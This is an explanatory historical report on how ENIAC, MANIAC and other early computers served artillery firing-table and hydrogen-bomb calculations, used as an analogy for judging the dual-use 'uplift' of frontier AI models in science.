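# Early scientific computers in weapons design, and what they suggest about AI that speeds up science

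## What is being compared, and why?

The first general-purpose electronic computers grew out of American military programmes of the 1940s and early 1950s. The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, from 1943 to 1945, because Army staff could not calculate aiming tables for gunners fast enough. ENIAC was finished too late to produce those tables during the war. Its first job, as the historian Seidel recounts in *Physics Today*, was the "Los Alamos problem", a calculation about the Super, Edward Teller's early concept for a hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, then built its own computer, MANIAC, which started work in spring 1952. Scientists were soon using such computers to study the weather, cosmic rays and the genetic code.

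A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, and it then responds to requests in ordinary language. Researchers in almost any field use such models to write software, look for proofs and analyse results. This is the second time in a century that science has acquired such a general instrument. The first was the electronic computer, which was used for weapons work before anything else. This report covers what that history suggests about frontier models. The comparison matters because governments and companies now have to decide who may use these models and for what, and few other research tools as broad as the computer have such a long record of military use.

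### Calculation before electronics

Until the mid-1940s a "computer" was usually a person, more often a woman than a man, who worked down a sheet of instructions using a desk calculator, an electromechanical machine about the size of a typewriter. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) describes the sheets that Mary Frankel drew up there. A sheet for finding the value halfway between two entries in a table would have one row for looking up the first number, another for the second, a third for their sum and a fourth for half of that. Every operation needed this much detail, and for complicated ones the computers handed the work from desk to desk. The first computers at Los Alamos were wives of the technical staff, and members of the Women's Army Corps eventually replaced them.

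The Army's own centre for such work was the Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland. It produced firing tables, which gunners use to aim a given gun and shell at each range and in each set of conditions. The laboratory had assembled about 200 human computers and still expected to fall short of what the combat services were asking for, according to *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945), which ENIAC's builders wrote during the machine's acceptance test.

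It also had machines of two older kinds. One was the differential analyser, a mechanical device that Vannevar Bush had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its moving parts represented the quantities in an equation, so running the machine traced out a solution. It was quick, but its accuracy depended on how precisely the parts had been cut and how worn they were, and the number of arithmetic units limited the size of the problems it could handle.

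The other kind was punched-card office equipment. Herman Hollerith had developed punched-card tabulators for the 1890 census, and businesses later used them for sales, stock and payroll. Each number was recorded as a pattern of holes in a card, and there were separate machines for sorting, adding, multiplying and copying. Astronomers realized they could use the same equipment to calculate orbits. Los Alamos took the idea from them and received its own set of machines in April 1944.

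*Computing & Computers*, a 1983 account by the Los Alamos scientists Harlow and Metropolis, one of whom had been there at the time, describes how this worked in practice. The most urgent problem was to calculate the course of an implosion, the violent inward squeeze that one type of atomic bomb relies on. Each card represented one point in space at one moment, and a deck of cards represented the whole implosion at that moment. To advance the calculation by one step, the staff ran the deck through about a dozen machines, each of which took one to five seconds per card. Dust on the electrical contacts caused an error in at least one step in three.

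To check that the punched-card machines were working properly, a group of human computers ran the same calculation as a production line, with each person doing the job of one machine. The physicist Richard Feynman turned the check into a race, and the people were ahead until the tedium began to slow them down. On that occasion, at least, the machines' advantage was more in endurance than in speed.

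### What "general-purpose" meant, and the two machines

Eckert and colleagues saw much of the experimental work of their day as a roundabout way of solving equations. The Ballistic Research Laboratory's supersonic wind tunnel spent about 30% of its time on airflow problems whose equations mathematicians could write down but not solve. The tunnel could handle only airflow problems, and a differential analyser could handle only a somewhat wider range. But a digital machine was general enough for any practical purpose if its operators could direct it to do ordinary arithmetic "in any desired sequence on any given set of numbers". It could work on any problem that somebody could break down into steps of arithmetic, and the report gave examples from quantum mechanics, chemistry, astrophysics, weather and statistics.

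They called ENIAC only "(reasonably)" all-purpose. The Army had ordered a device for one family of equations, and although the builders widened the plans during the project, the machine was still at its best on fairly simple calculations repeated many times. Its operators set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. With checking, this took weeks, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), although modifications in 1948 made changing problems much quicker.

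The same history supplies the ENIAC figures below. Those for MANIAC come from BRL (1961), the Ballistic Research Laboratory's survey of American computers.

| | ENIAC | MANIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Army (Ballistic Research Laboratory) | Los Alamos |
| In service | 1945 to 1955 | from March 1952 |
| Cost | $486,804 | about $250,000, plus $48,000 for a fast printer and a magnetic drum |
| Vacuum tubes | 19,000 | 2,400 |
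| Electrical power | 174 kilowatts | 35 kilowatts |
| Floor area | 1,800 square feet | 20 square feet |
| One addition | 200 millionths of a second | 80 millionths of a second |
| One multiplication | 2.6 thousandths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| Fast memory | 20 numbers of ten decimal digits | 1,024 numbers of 40 binary digits |

ENIAC's price started at $61,700, for six months of research and a report, and nine supplements to the contract raised it nearly eightfold. The two floor areas probably do not measure the same thing. ENIAC's forty main panels, each two feet wide and two and a half feet deep, would cover about 200 square feet, so the larger figure must include much of the room around them. MANIAC's figure seems to cover only the cabinet.

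MANIAC was only two or three times faster than ENIAC at arithmetic, but the difference in memory was larger. ENIAC could hold twenty numbers at electronic speed, and often fewer than sixteen of those places were free for intermediate results. Any others had to be punched onto cards and read back in. MANIAC stored fifty times as many numbers on forty cathode-ray tubes, according to the Computer History Museum's *MANIAC Williams Tube memory*. It stored its instructions in the same form as its data, and an operator could fill the whole memory from paper tape in 48 seconds. It was still very slow by later standards. A Los Alamos report quoted in *computing at los alamos*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an early chess program that had to use a six-by-six board and still took about ten minutes per move.

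### Why bomb designers had to calculate

Nuclear weapons get their energy from two processes. In fission, the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium or plutonium absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, and if enough of them do, the reaction grows explosively. The bombs of 1945 worked this way.

In fusion, the nuclei of light atoms, in practice heavy forms of hydrogen, join and release energy. The nuclei repel one another electrically, so they fuse in quantity only at temperatures of many millions of degrees, which is why physicists call the process thermonuclear. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to reach those temperatures.

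Engineers usually learn by building something, breaking it and building it again. Harlow and Metropolis point out that atomic bombs could not be field-tested on any large scale. Fissile material was extremely scarce during the war, and every full test used some up. A test also gives one result for one design, and it is hard to take measurements inside a nuclear explosion. People at Los Alamos feared that they had missed some vital factor. Simulated explosions partly addressed these problems, because the theorists could work through a series of designs on paper and see what changed from one to the next.

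Physicists had long preferred problems whose equations they could solve with pen and paper, or problems close enough to those that a small correction would do. Inside a bomb, materials flow, heat up and release energy all at once, and each process alters the others, so no simple formula describes what happens. The only way to calculate it was to divide space and time into small pieces and do the arithmetic for each one, which was exhausting work for a room of people with desk calculators.

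### Dual-use and uplift

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. ENIAC was dual-use from its conception. John Mauchly, who proposed it, got the idea partly from work on weather and physics and partly from calculating the paths of shells. The Army's history lists weather prediction and cosmic-ray studies among ENIAC's later jobs, alongside ballistics and atomic energy. The same circuits did all of these jobs, so an observer who watched only the additions and multiplications could not have known which one was running.

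The term "dual-use" doesn't specify how much a tool helps with either purpose. That help is usually called uplift, meaning the extra speed, success or reach that a tool gives a person or programme compared with what they would have managed without it. This counterfactual is easy to forget, but an estimate of uplift is only as good as the estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

Suppose a laboratory must finish 100 calculations before it can settle a design. The calculations would take 100 days with desk calculators, ten days with the punched-card machines the laboratory already owns, and one day with a new electronic computer. The computer is therefore a hundred times faster than the desk calculators and ten times faster than the machines it would replace. Making and measuring parts then takes another 190 days, so the computer shortens the whole project from 200 days to 191,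 a saving of 4.5%. The workshop is the bottleneck, the step that sets the pace of the whole project, and faster calculation doesn't speed it up. All three figures are correct for different comparisons, but only the 4.5% measures how much sooner the laboratory has its device.

The answer also depends on who is using the tool. The same machine might save a few months for an establishment with 200 trained human computers and a punched-card department, and let a lone physicist with a slide rule attempt something otherwise hopeless. In the definition, "reach" refers to this second effect, which a ratio of times does not capture.

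Eckert and colleagues worked through a real case with most of these features, the mathematician I. E. Segal's method for calculating the air pressure on a pointed shell flying faster than sound. One solution needed around 90 multiplications at each of a thousand points. ENIAC would do the arithmetic in about five minutes, but its memory was so small that it would need some 20 more minutes to punch intermediate results onto cards. They allowed half an hour in all. For a good electromechanical machine, they assumed 25 hours of arithmetic and 8 of printing. By these estimates, ENIAC was about 300 times faster at the arithmetic but only about 66 times faster at the whole job, because punching cards took most of its time.

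A useful set of tables required about 250 solutions, which would take 125 hours on ENIAC and roughly 8,000 on the older kind of machine. These forecasts assumed the machine never broke down. But nobody was going to spend 8,000 hours on the problem. Without an electronic computer, according to the report, the laboratory would have used the wind tunnel or the firing range. The uplift therefore depends on how 125 hours of computing compares with the time those experiments would have taken and the quality of their results. The report gives no figure for either.

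Researchers can fill such a gap directly for AI models by giving a model to half of a group of people, withholding it from the other half, and comparing what they achieve. Nobody can rerun 1945 without ENIAC, so the evidence for early computers is indirect, such as how long older methods took on similar problems, how far other countries got with weaker machines or none, and what the people involved remembered. Their memories deserve some caution, since much of the testimony comes from people who built the machines or had fought to get time on them.

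## How did ENIAC calculate the paths of shells?

The Army wanted ENIAC to solve the equations that describe a shell in flight. Some guns of the Second World War could fire twenty miles or more, as Ceruzzi notes in *Faster, Faster* (1983), so their crews often could not see the target. Their firing tables listed the barrel angle for each range, with corrections for wind, air temperature and density, and the shell's weight, speed on leaving the gun and sideways drift.

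Each combination of gun and shell needed its own table. The gun and its propellant charge determine how fast the shell starts, and the shell's shape and weight determine how quickly the air slows it, so changing any of these changes every number in the table. Until 1943 the Ballistic Research Laboratory had drag figures for only a few standard shapes, and for a new shell it used the figures for the most similar one. Better instruments then let it measure the drag of each new design, according to Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*.

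The number of trajectories needed for a table depended on the method. Popular accounts say at least 2,000, but a Swiss ordnance office in 1938, quoted in the online history *Analog Computers*, listed only about twenty for one anti-aircraft shell with one charge. Once people working by hand had a standard trajectory, they could use a much shorter calculation to find trajectories for slightly different wind or air density. Harry Reed, who joined the laboratory in 1950 and programmed ENIAC, recalled in Bergin's *50 Years of Army Computing* (2000) that on the machine it was easier to "just calculate 10,000 trajectories for all the conditions you wanted".

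In June 1942 the laboratory hired the University of Pennsylvania's differential analyser to supplement its own, and in September it opened a computing branch there. Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* (1996) gathers the recollections of people who worked in the branch. Kathleen McNulty, a new mathematics graduate, arrived in the summer of 1942 and found about twelve women and four men working at desk calculators in an old classroom. When the Army could find no more women with mathematics degrees, it hired and trained other graduates, then high school leavers. At one point about 100 women worked in two shifts, each picking up the trajectories the last had left unfinished. Polachek recalls in *Before the ENIAC* (1997) that the backlog still grew.

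### The equations, worked by hand

Let x be the distance that the shell has travelled forward and y its height. Write x′ and y′ for its forward and upward speeds, and x″ and y″ for the rates at which those speeds change. The standard equations for its flight are:

x″ = −F x′

y″ = −F y′ − g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and F represents air resistance. F is G(v) × H(y) ÷ C, where G is the drag on a standard shell at speed v, H accounts for the air getting thinner with height, and C adjusts for the particular shell's shape.

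No formula gives the shell's path, because G is a curve that experimenters measured on a firing range, and it climbs steeply near the speed of sound. The only way to find the path is to move the shell forward by a short time, recalculate its speed, and repeat. The astronomer Forest Moulton brought this approach, called numerical integration, to American gunnery during the First World War.

In this example with invented numbers, a shell leaves the gun moving forward at 400 metres per second and upward at 300, so its speed along its path is 500. We take g as 10 and ignore the thinning of the air with height. The drag table gives F as 0.050 at a speed of 500, 0.047 at 470 and 0.044 at 440. Each step covers one second.

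At the start, drag reduces the forward speed by 0.050 × 400 = 20 metres per second each second. It reduces the upward speed by 15, and gravity reduces it by another 10, for a total of 25. If those rates held for the whole second, the speeds would fall to 380 and 275. But a slower shell meets less resistance, and at these trial speeds the rates would be only 17.9 and 22.9. The method used on ENIAC, named after the mathematician Karl Heun, averages the rates at the start and at the trial point. The averages are about 19 and 24, so the second step starts from corrected speeds of 381 and 276.

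| Time | Forward speed | Upward speed | Speed along path | F | Forward rate of change | Upward rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 400 | 300 | 500 | 0.050 | −20.0 | −25.0 |
| 1 s, trial | 380 | 275 | 469 | 0.047 | −17.9 | −22.9 |
| 1 s, corrected | 381 | 276 | 470 | 0.047 | −17.9 | −23.0 |
| 2 s, trial | 363 | 253 | 442 | 0.044 | −16.0 | −21.1 |
| 2 s, corrected | 364 | 254 | | | | |

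Averaging the starting and trial speeds gives the distance covered in each second. After two seconds the shell is 762 metres forward and 552 metres up. The calculation repeats until the height returns to zero, and the forward distance, x, is then the range.

An Army textbook of 1921 reduced the work to looking up numbers in printed tables, adding them and writing the results on a form. It used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. By the 1940s the human computers had desk calculators, but they still worked on large sheets divided into columns. Unlike Heun's formulas, theirs used the results of several earlier steps, so each step could cover more time.

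### The same steps inside ENIAC

ENIAC had twenty accumulators, which took the place of the columns on the sheet. Each held a ten-digit number and its sign. Each digit had a ring of ten electronic switches, one for each value from 0 to 9, and each incoming pulse moved the ring on by one place. To add 7 to a digit standing at 5, another unit sent seven pulses. The ring went past 9, stopped at 2, and passed one pulse to the next ring as the carry.

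Operators entered the drag curve by hand on a function table, a bank of knobs with room for 104 entries. The shell's speed would rarely match an entry exactly, so the table could also send out neighbouring entries, and the arithmetic units calculated a value in between. For example, if the entries were 0.046 at a speed of 460 and 0.047 at 470, a speed of 469 would give 0.0469.

The curve climbed steeply near the speed of sound, so one rule for filling the gaps would not work for all of it. The engineers divided the curve into three zones. They planned to mark each zone with a 9 in one of three spare columns of the table, and ENIAC would turn that 9 into a control signal that started the right procedure. ENIAC could thus use a number to choose between instructions. The historian Thomas Haigh traces this ability to the planning of trajectory calculations, in a message quoted by Lewis (2015).

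The sequence of operations was in the cables. As Haigh, Priestley and Rope explain in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (2014), operators used switches on each unit to fix what it would do when a control pulse arrived, and the pulse itself meant only "Go!" When the unit had finished, it sent out a pulse of its own, which a cable carried to whichever unit had to act next. Separate cables carried the numbers. In outline, one step of a trajectory went like this:

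1. The multiplier squared the two speeds, and an accumulator added the squares to give the shell's speed along its path.
2. A function table supplied the drag for that speed, and the multiplier adjusted it for height and for the shell's shape, which gave F.
3. The multiplier worked out F x′ and F y′, and accumulators took these, and gravity, off the two speeds.
4. The same units repeated the work at the trial speeds, averaged the two sets of rates and updated the speeds, distance and height.
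5. A unit called the master programmer, which counted repetitions and could respond to a result, started the next step or ended the run.

A shell's state at any moment can be described by its position, its speed, the time and a few working values. ENIAC's twenty accumulators could hold these numbers, even though, by Reed's account, arithmetic tied up about half of them. Human computers used subtler formulas that relied on the results of earlier steps, which ENIAC had no room to store. Its programmers therefore went back to a cruder method and made up for its lower accuracy by using much shorter steps.

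Shorter steps created a new problem because ENIAC rounded the result of each step, and these small errors could build up over hundreds of steps. The drag figures made this worse because they were accurate to only four digits. The laboratory assigned the mathematician I. J. Schoenberg to smooth them, and his methods grew into the theory of splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simpler pieces.

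The small memory was a bigger obstacle for other problems. Reed's simulation of a guided missile for General Electric had too many variables for the machine, so he packed two numbers into each accumulator, used all 3,000 function-table switches and had to wire in a special instruction. Problems involving the flow of air or metal are harder still, because the machine has to track many points in space at once, as the punched-card decks at Los Alamos did.

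### Twenty hours and thirty seconds

Many accounts say that ENIAC cut the time needed to calculate a trajectory from 20 hours to 30 seconds. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) gives both figures for a shell that flies for 60 seconds, and gives 15 minutes for the differential analyser. Weik knew the subject well but was not a neutral judge, because he worked at the Ballistic Research Laboratory and had help with the article from Herman Goldstine and Paul Gillon, the two officers who had done most to get ENIAC built.

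The 20 hours is probably towards the high end. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours, and Ceruzzi says only "at least several hours". Bullynck reports that the analyser was about fifty times faster than a person, not counting the time to set it up. If the analyser took 15 minutes, a person would have taken about 12.5 hours, and if it took 20 minutes, as Ceruzzi says, nearly 17. A German author in 1937 gave 10 to 20 hours for the usual methods, though the Swiss office allowed 45 for an "exact" trajectory.

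The figure of 30 seconds is more credible. ENIAC's multiplier could do at most about 11,500 multiplications in that time. A step like those above needs about fifteen, so there was time for several hundred steps, or roughly one for every tenth of a second of flight. W. Barkley Fritz, who later ran the ENIAC branch, recalled that the machine could calculate a trajectory faster than the shell flew it. A trajectory worked by hand is usually said to take 750 multiplications, which ENIAC could have done in two seconds. ENIAC therefore used much of its speed on the extra steps that its small memory made necessary.

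| Method | One 60-second trajectory | 2,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Desk calculator | 10 to 20 hours | 20,000 to 40,000 hours |
| Differential analyser | 15 to 20 minutes | 500 to 670 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 17 hours |

These times leave out set-up and breakdowns. The totals in the right-hand column are for working out every trajectory in full, which overstates the work for people who could take short cuts. The analyser's total is about three to four weeks of continuous running, which fits the historian Paul Edwards's (2015) estimate that Aberdeen's analyser produced about one table every 30 days. ENIAC was over a thousand times faster than a person, but only 30 to 40 times faster than the best machine the laboratory already had.

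### What the Army got for its money

The need for firing tables had justified ENIAC's cost, but the machine came too late to help gunners during the war. It started on the Los Alamos problem in December 1945, after the war had ended. Betty Snyder and Jean Jennings, two of its first six operators, wrote a trajectory program for the public demonstration in February 1946, and Haigh dates the first real trajectory work to that August at the latest. The wartime tables came from people using desk calculators and from the analysers. For the last eight months of the war, Aberdeen also had two IBM calculators that used electromechanical switches, according to Columbia University's computing history.

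ENIAC took much longer to enter regular service. The Army moved it to Aberdeen in the winter of 1946–47 and restarted it in August 1947. Haigh and Priestley report in *Working on ENIAC* that in December it did only two hours of productive work a week, while checking and repairing the hardware took up 49% of the time. Repairs and a new programming method introduced in 1948 helped, and for its last six years ENIAC ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week.

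U.S. Army Ordnance reported in a 1961 history that ENIAC had operated successfully for 80,223 hours. Only about 85,500 hours passed between the start of 1946 and the machine's shutdown in October 1955, and it was in pieces or being reassembled for about seven months of that time. The total must therefore include nearly every hour when ENIAC was ready to run, even when it was producing no results.

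The same history calls ENIAC "the major instrument for the computation of all ballistic tables" for the Army and Air Force. Weik's article contains the same sentence, so it is not independent support. ENIAC could have calculated the trajectories for all the Army's tables even though, by Haigh's figure, it spent only about 20% of its time on trajectories from 1949 to 1955. In a 100-hour week, that is 20 hours, enough for 2,400 trajectories at 30 seconds each. At 2,000 trajectories per table, that is more than one table a week, compared with one a month from the analyser.

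ENIAC's trajectories still had to be turned into a firing table. ENIAC calculated where a shell would land for a given aim, but a gunner needs the aim for a given target, so somebody had to work that out from the results. The firing-table staff also smoothed the numbers by eye before a typist copied them out. Reed offered to do the smoothing and printing by machine, but the staff refused. When he asked them to describe their method, they told him it was hard to explain. They accepted his offer only when the Army needed tables for its 280-millimetre atomic cannon. Its shells had to burst in the air, so the tables had to cover height as well as range, and there were far too many numbers to smooth by hand. Reed's group did the whole job by machine and printed the tables on an IBM tabulator with a new ribbon and good paper.

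## How much did computers contribute to the first hydrogen bomb?

The Army could make firing tables before it had ENIAC, but too slowly. The hydrogen bomb was a harder problem because nobody knew whether it could work. Los Alamos spent more than five years trying to find out whether the Super, Edward Teller's first concept, would explode. By the end of 1950 the Super's prospects looked very poor. In 1951 the laboratory turned to a different concept, and in November 1952 it tested a device based on it, code-named Mike.

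Electronic computers probably saved years on the last of these stages but mattered less at the two turning points before it. Two mathematicians using dice and a slide rule produced the first strong evidence against the Super, and the concept that replaced it did not come from a calculation.

### Why a test could not settle the question

The physicist J. Carson Mark, who led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos from 1947, wrote a history of this work in 1954. The laboratory released it in unclassified form twenty years later as *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (Mark, 1974). Mark explains that a few laboratory measurements and some fairly simple theory had been enough to show that a fission bomb could explode, and the wartime calculations were mostly about finding a good design. Showing that the Super could work at all required a detailed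 calculation of the whole explosion. A failed test would not have ruled the Super out, because the designers might only have chosen the wrong arrangement or not made the fuel hot enough.

The main fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is very hard to ignite. Designers needed to know whether a fission bomb could ignite the fuel, and whether the reaction would then spread through the rest of the deuterium or die out. Adding tritium, a still heavier and radioactive form of hydrogen, made ignition easier, but tritium had to come from the same reactors that made plutonium for fission bombs. Whether the weapon was practical therefore depended on how much tritium it needed.

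Rough estimates were not much use because the fuel would lose energy about as fast as it produced it. If a fire produces 100 units of heat each second and loses 95, it will grow, but a 10% error in either number could lead to a prediction that it will go out.

The theorists also had to calculate a fission explosion in detail before they could begin on fusion, because the fission explosion would provide the heat. During the war they could check their fission calculations against experiments on parts of the bomb, but they had no similar way to check their calculations for fusion.

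### ENIAC's first problem

In spring 1945 Teller planned to run the ignition problem on punched-card machines at Columbia University, because those at Los Alamos were fully occupied with implosion. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised both Los Alamos and the Ballistic Research Laboratory, arranged for it to run on ENIAC instead. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nicholas Metropolis’ Interview*, recorded in 1993, the physicist Nicholas Metropolis, who worked on the calculation, recalled von Neumann's argument that the Los Alamos problem would be a better test of the new machine than the Army's own problems, because it would use about 95% of ENIAC's control units and theirs only about 25%.

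Fitzpatrick's history *Igniting The Light Elements* (1998) describes the run from the laboratory's own records. Metropolis, Stanley Frankel and Anthony Turkevich began in December 1945 and took about six weeks. They had to set up thousands of steps with plugs and switches, and their data filled a million punched cards. The program solved three linked equations for mixtures of deuterium and tritium, with various starting temperatures and proportions of tritium, to see whether the reaction would sustain itself and ignite pure deuterium.

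The calculation covered ignition but not the spread of the burning. It was one-dimensional, meaning that a single distance described each point in the fuel. The physicists left out several ways that radiation moves energy into and out of the fuel. In 1947 Teller thought the most serious simplification was that fast neutrons could not escape sideways. According to Mark, including any one of the missing effects would have overloaded the machine. Some omissions made ignition look easier than it was and others made it look harder, so the size and even the direction of the total error were unclear.

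The people involved disagreed about what the results meant. Metropolis remembered that he and Frankel found them encouraging, while Turkevich remembered them as unpromising. Thirty-one people met at Los Alamos in April 1946 to review the results, and the conference report concluded that a super-bomb could probably be built and would work. The physicist Robert Serber, who attended, found this conclusion "really incredible" and believed that Teller had written it. He and Teller agreed on more cautious wording, but none of it appeared in the final report. The three who had run the program wrote that much of the time should be "written off to education", since they had been learning to use the machine.

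### Waiting for better machines

Teller recognized that ENIAC was too small. In September 1947 he proposed waiting about two years, until faster computers and some further experiments were available, before deciding whether to put a large effort into the Super or into another design of his. Mark notes that the phrase "when high-speed computing machinery becomes available" appeared repeatedly in the laboratory's reports between 1946 and 1950.

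By the end of 1947 the theorists had done what they could with simplified versions of the problem. In autumn 1948 a group began to prepare a full calculation for the computer that von Neumann was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The physicists Foster and Cerda Evans did most of the work. Von Neumann expected the machine to be ready by the end of 1949. The Evanses stopped their preparations that December because they were so far ahead of the engineers, and the machine could not run their program until about the end of 1952. Los Alamos had meanwhile authorized Metropolis to build a similar computer, MANIAC, largely for calculations on the Super.

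The laboratory waited three years for a computer, but it was also short of staff. Mark counts only eight people who could help direct its theoretical work at the end of 1946, and 22 at the end of 1949. A housing shortage made it hard to recruit more. Los Alamos did have some computer time in those years, but chose to use it for fission bombs, which had priority. It went back to ENIAC in 1948 to work on those, and according to Fitzpatrick, nobody ran another hydrogen bomb problem on the machine until 1950.

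Even with a fast machine, a new kind of problem could take years to solve. In late 1947 the laboratory started two separate calculations of a fission explosion, which it needed both for better fission bombs and as a starting point for the Super. The smaller one, Baby Hippo, used desk calculators and punched cards. The larger, Hippo, was for an advanced computer, and the staff expected it to take a year to prepare and then to run quickly. Both calculations were about twice as hard as they had thought. By January 1950 Baby Hippo had got about halfway through the explosion. Hippo was ready the next month, on a large IBM machine that the company kept on public display in Manhattan, and by June, according to Mark, it had produced two complete results. It had taken more than two years to prepare and about four months to run, so a faster machine would have shortened only the run.

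### Dice, slide rules and ENIAC again

In December 1949, while the Evanses' program waited for its computer, Los Alamos started two smaller calculations of ignition to find out how much tritium the Super would need. One group prepared a version for ENIAC, which they expected to take six months. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett began a simpler version by hand, to get a less precise answer sooner.

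They used the Monte Carlo method, which estimates how a complicated system behaves by following many randomly chosen cases through it. Ulam had suggested it a few years earlier for use on computers. In the hand version, Everett threw dice to decide what happened at each stage and worked out the consequences with a slide rule. If a particle had one chance in six of escaping, for example, he could let it escape whenever a die showed a one. After enough throws, the average would approach the true behaviour if the probabilities were right.

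President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue its work on the hydrogen bomb. Ulam and Everett were then about halfway through their calculation. Before the end of February they had found that they had assumed far too little tritium, though their figure was in line with the estimates of the time. Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston carried out a second calculation with more tritium, and the fuel still did not ignite. In June Ulam told a laboratory committee that the prospects looked "miserable".

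The ENIAC calculation started at the beginning of June, and its first results agreed with the answer that people using slide rules had reached about three months before it started. Fitzpatrick reports that the group gave up the calculation that summer because the laboratory's contract for time on the machine had run out and the results were so discouraging. ENIAC was far faster at arithmetic, but preparing a problem for it took much longer, and the rough slide-rule answer was good enough to show that something was wrong. ENIAC added a more detailed check by a separate method, which must have made the bad news harder to dismiss.

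Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi then looked at whether the burning would spread if the fuel could somehow be ignited. Elliott and Miriam Planck again did the arithmetic by hand, for four sets of assumptions. In every case the reaction died out.

Teller was not convinced. That autumn he told the scientific advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, that the calculations were too simple to be accurate and that better ones might be more favourable. Fermi thought better ones would only confirm the result. Metropolis also considered the hand calculation crude, and he objected when Ulam said that the Super would "never" work. They could not settle this in 1950. But Teller's earlier optimism had rested on even weaker calculations. Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime Theoretical Division, testified at the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's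 security clearance that the new calculations showed that the basis for the technical optimism of autumn 1949 had been "very shaky" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

### The Teller-Ulam design and the Mike test

In January 1951 Ulam thought of compressing the fusion fuel very strongly before it burned. Teller was sceptical at first, then saw a better way to achieve the compression, and the two men issued a report in March. Teller and a younger colleague, Frederic de Hoffmann, soon added another important part. The result was the Teller-Ulam design, the basis for working hydrogen bombs. Historians still argue over how much credit each person deserves for the design, but they do not attribute it to a computer.

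Calculations did help lead to the first hydrogen bomb. There was little reason to search hard for another design while the Super looked promising, and the results of 1950 made it look unpromising. Metropolis thought that Ulam had overstated his case against the Super, but that the case helped by pushing people towards other ideas. The most important of the 1950 results, though, were worked out by hand, with dice and a slide rule.

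The new design was also easier to calculate. In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, Fitzpatrick argues that by choosing it, the laboratory bypassed the Super problem without solving it. Mark agrees that the new design needed less computation, although it still needed far more than a fission bomb. Some of the help the laboratory had expected from a faster computer therefore came from a better design.

Computers also helped present the idea. In mid-1951 the Commission's advisers met at Princeton to consider it. The physicist John Wheeler, who was setting up a group there to work on the design, was describing calculations whose results he did not yet have. He recalls in Web of Stories' *November 1, 1952* that his colleague Kenneth Ford then tapped at the window and passed in a roll of plotted computer output, which Wheeler stuck to the blackboard. The advisers, who had opposed an all-out effort on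 the Super in 1949, backed the new design at this meeting. The design itself probably did more to persuade them than the plotted results.

The main calculations followed between mid-1951 and mid-1952. Wheeler's group had planned to use the Princeton computer, but it was unfinished, so they used SEAC, at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. Los Alamos also used a UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in Philadelphia, and its own MANIAC from spring 1952. Mark writes that for a period that year, all three computers were running hydrogen bomb calculations almost full-time. In September, Wheeler reported that the fuel would probably burn very well. On 1 November, the Mike device exploded with a force of 10.4 megatons, hundreds of times the force of the 1945 bombs, and destroyed the Pacific island it stood on.

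MANIAC often gets too much credit. The Computer History Museum's *Los Alamos MANIAC computer* says it "did the calculations" for Mike. But MANIAC began work in March 1952, when most of the year-long calculation was over, and Metropolis said it was ready "just in time". SEAC and UNIVAC must have done a large share.

### When did anyone finish calculating the Super?

The Evanses' program ran at Princeton between February and July 1953, after the Mike test had made the question much less urgent. By Mark's account, it took three or four months of computing at eight hours a day and required roughly as many arithmetic operations as Los Alamos had performed in all its work since 1943, not counting those done on MANIAC.

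Von Neumann had once estimated that the problem would take 100 human computers four years. In 1949 he expected the Princeton machine to need 24 to 30 hours. The actual run took roughly 500 to 700 hours for two examples, or about ten times his forecast for each. The program may have grown in the meantime, but forecasts of how much a computer will help a project have to allow for longer runs than expected as well as late delivery.

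Mark treats the 1953 runs as the calculation the laboratory had been preparing since 1948. Fitzpatrick writes that nobody did a full calculation until the late 1960s, on Control Data 6600 computers. Metropolis gave a date of about 1970 in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and added that the Super "was actually shown to work".

They probably mean different things by a full calculation. The Princeton program included the effects that the first ENIAC run had left out, but it still treated the explosion as the same in every direction from the centre. The machines of the late 1960s could handle more physics and more realistic shapes. If Metropolis is right, Los Alamos gave up on a concept that could have worked in principle, based on calculations too rough to rule it out. The decision may still have been sensible, because a weapon that consumed so much tritium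 would have left the country with many fewer fission bombs, and by 1951 Los Alamos had something better to work on.

### How much faster one calculation became

Mark also recorded how long the laboratory took, at different dates, to calculate one example of an implosion. Elapsed time runs from the decision to do the calculation until the results were ready. Staff time is the total work of everybody involved. The last two columns compare each row with 1945, counting a month as 30 days for elapsed time and 22 eight-hour days for staff time.

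| Year | Equipment | Elapsed time | Staff time | Speed-up in elapsed time | Speed-up in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | IBM 601 | 3 months | 9 months | 1 | 1 |
| 1947 | IBM 601 | 2 months | 5 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | IBM 602 | 1½ months | 2 months | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1952 | MANIAC | 2 days | 2–3 days | 45 | 66–99 |
| 1954 | IBM 701 | 1–2 days | 2–3 days | 45–90 | 66–99 |
| 1974 | Not named | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | about 4,300 | about 6,300 |

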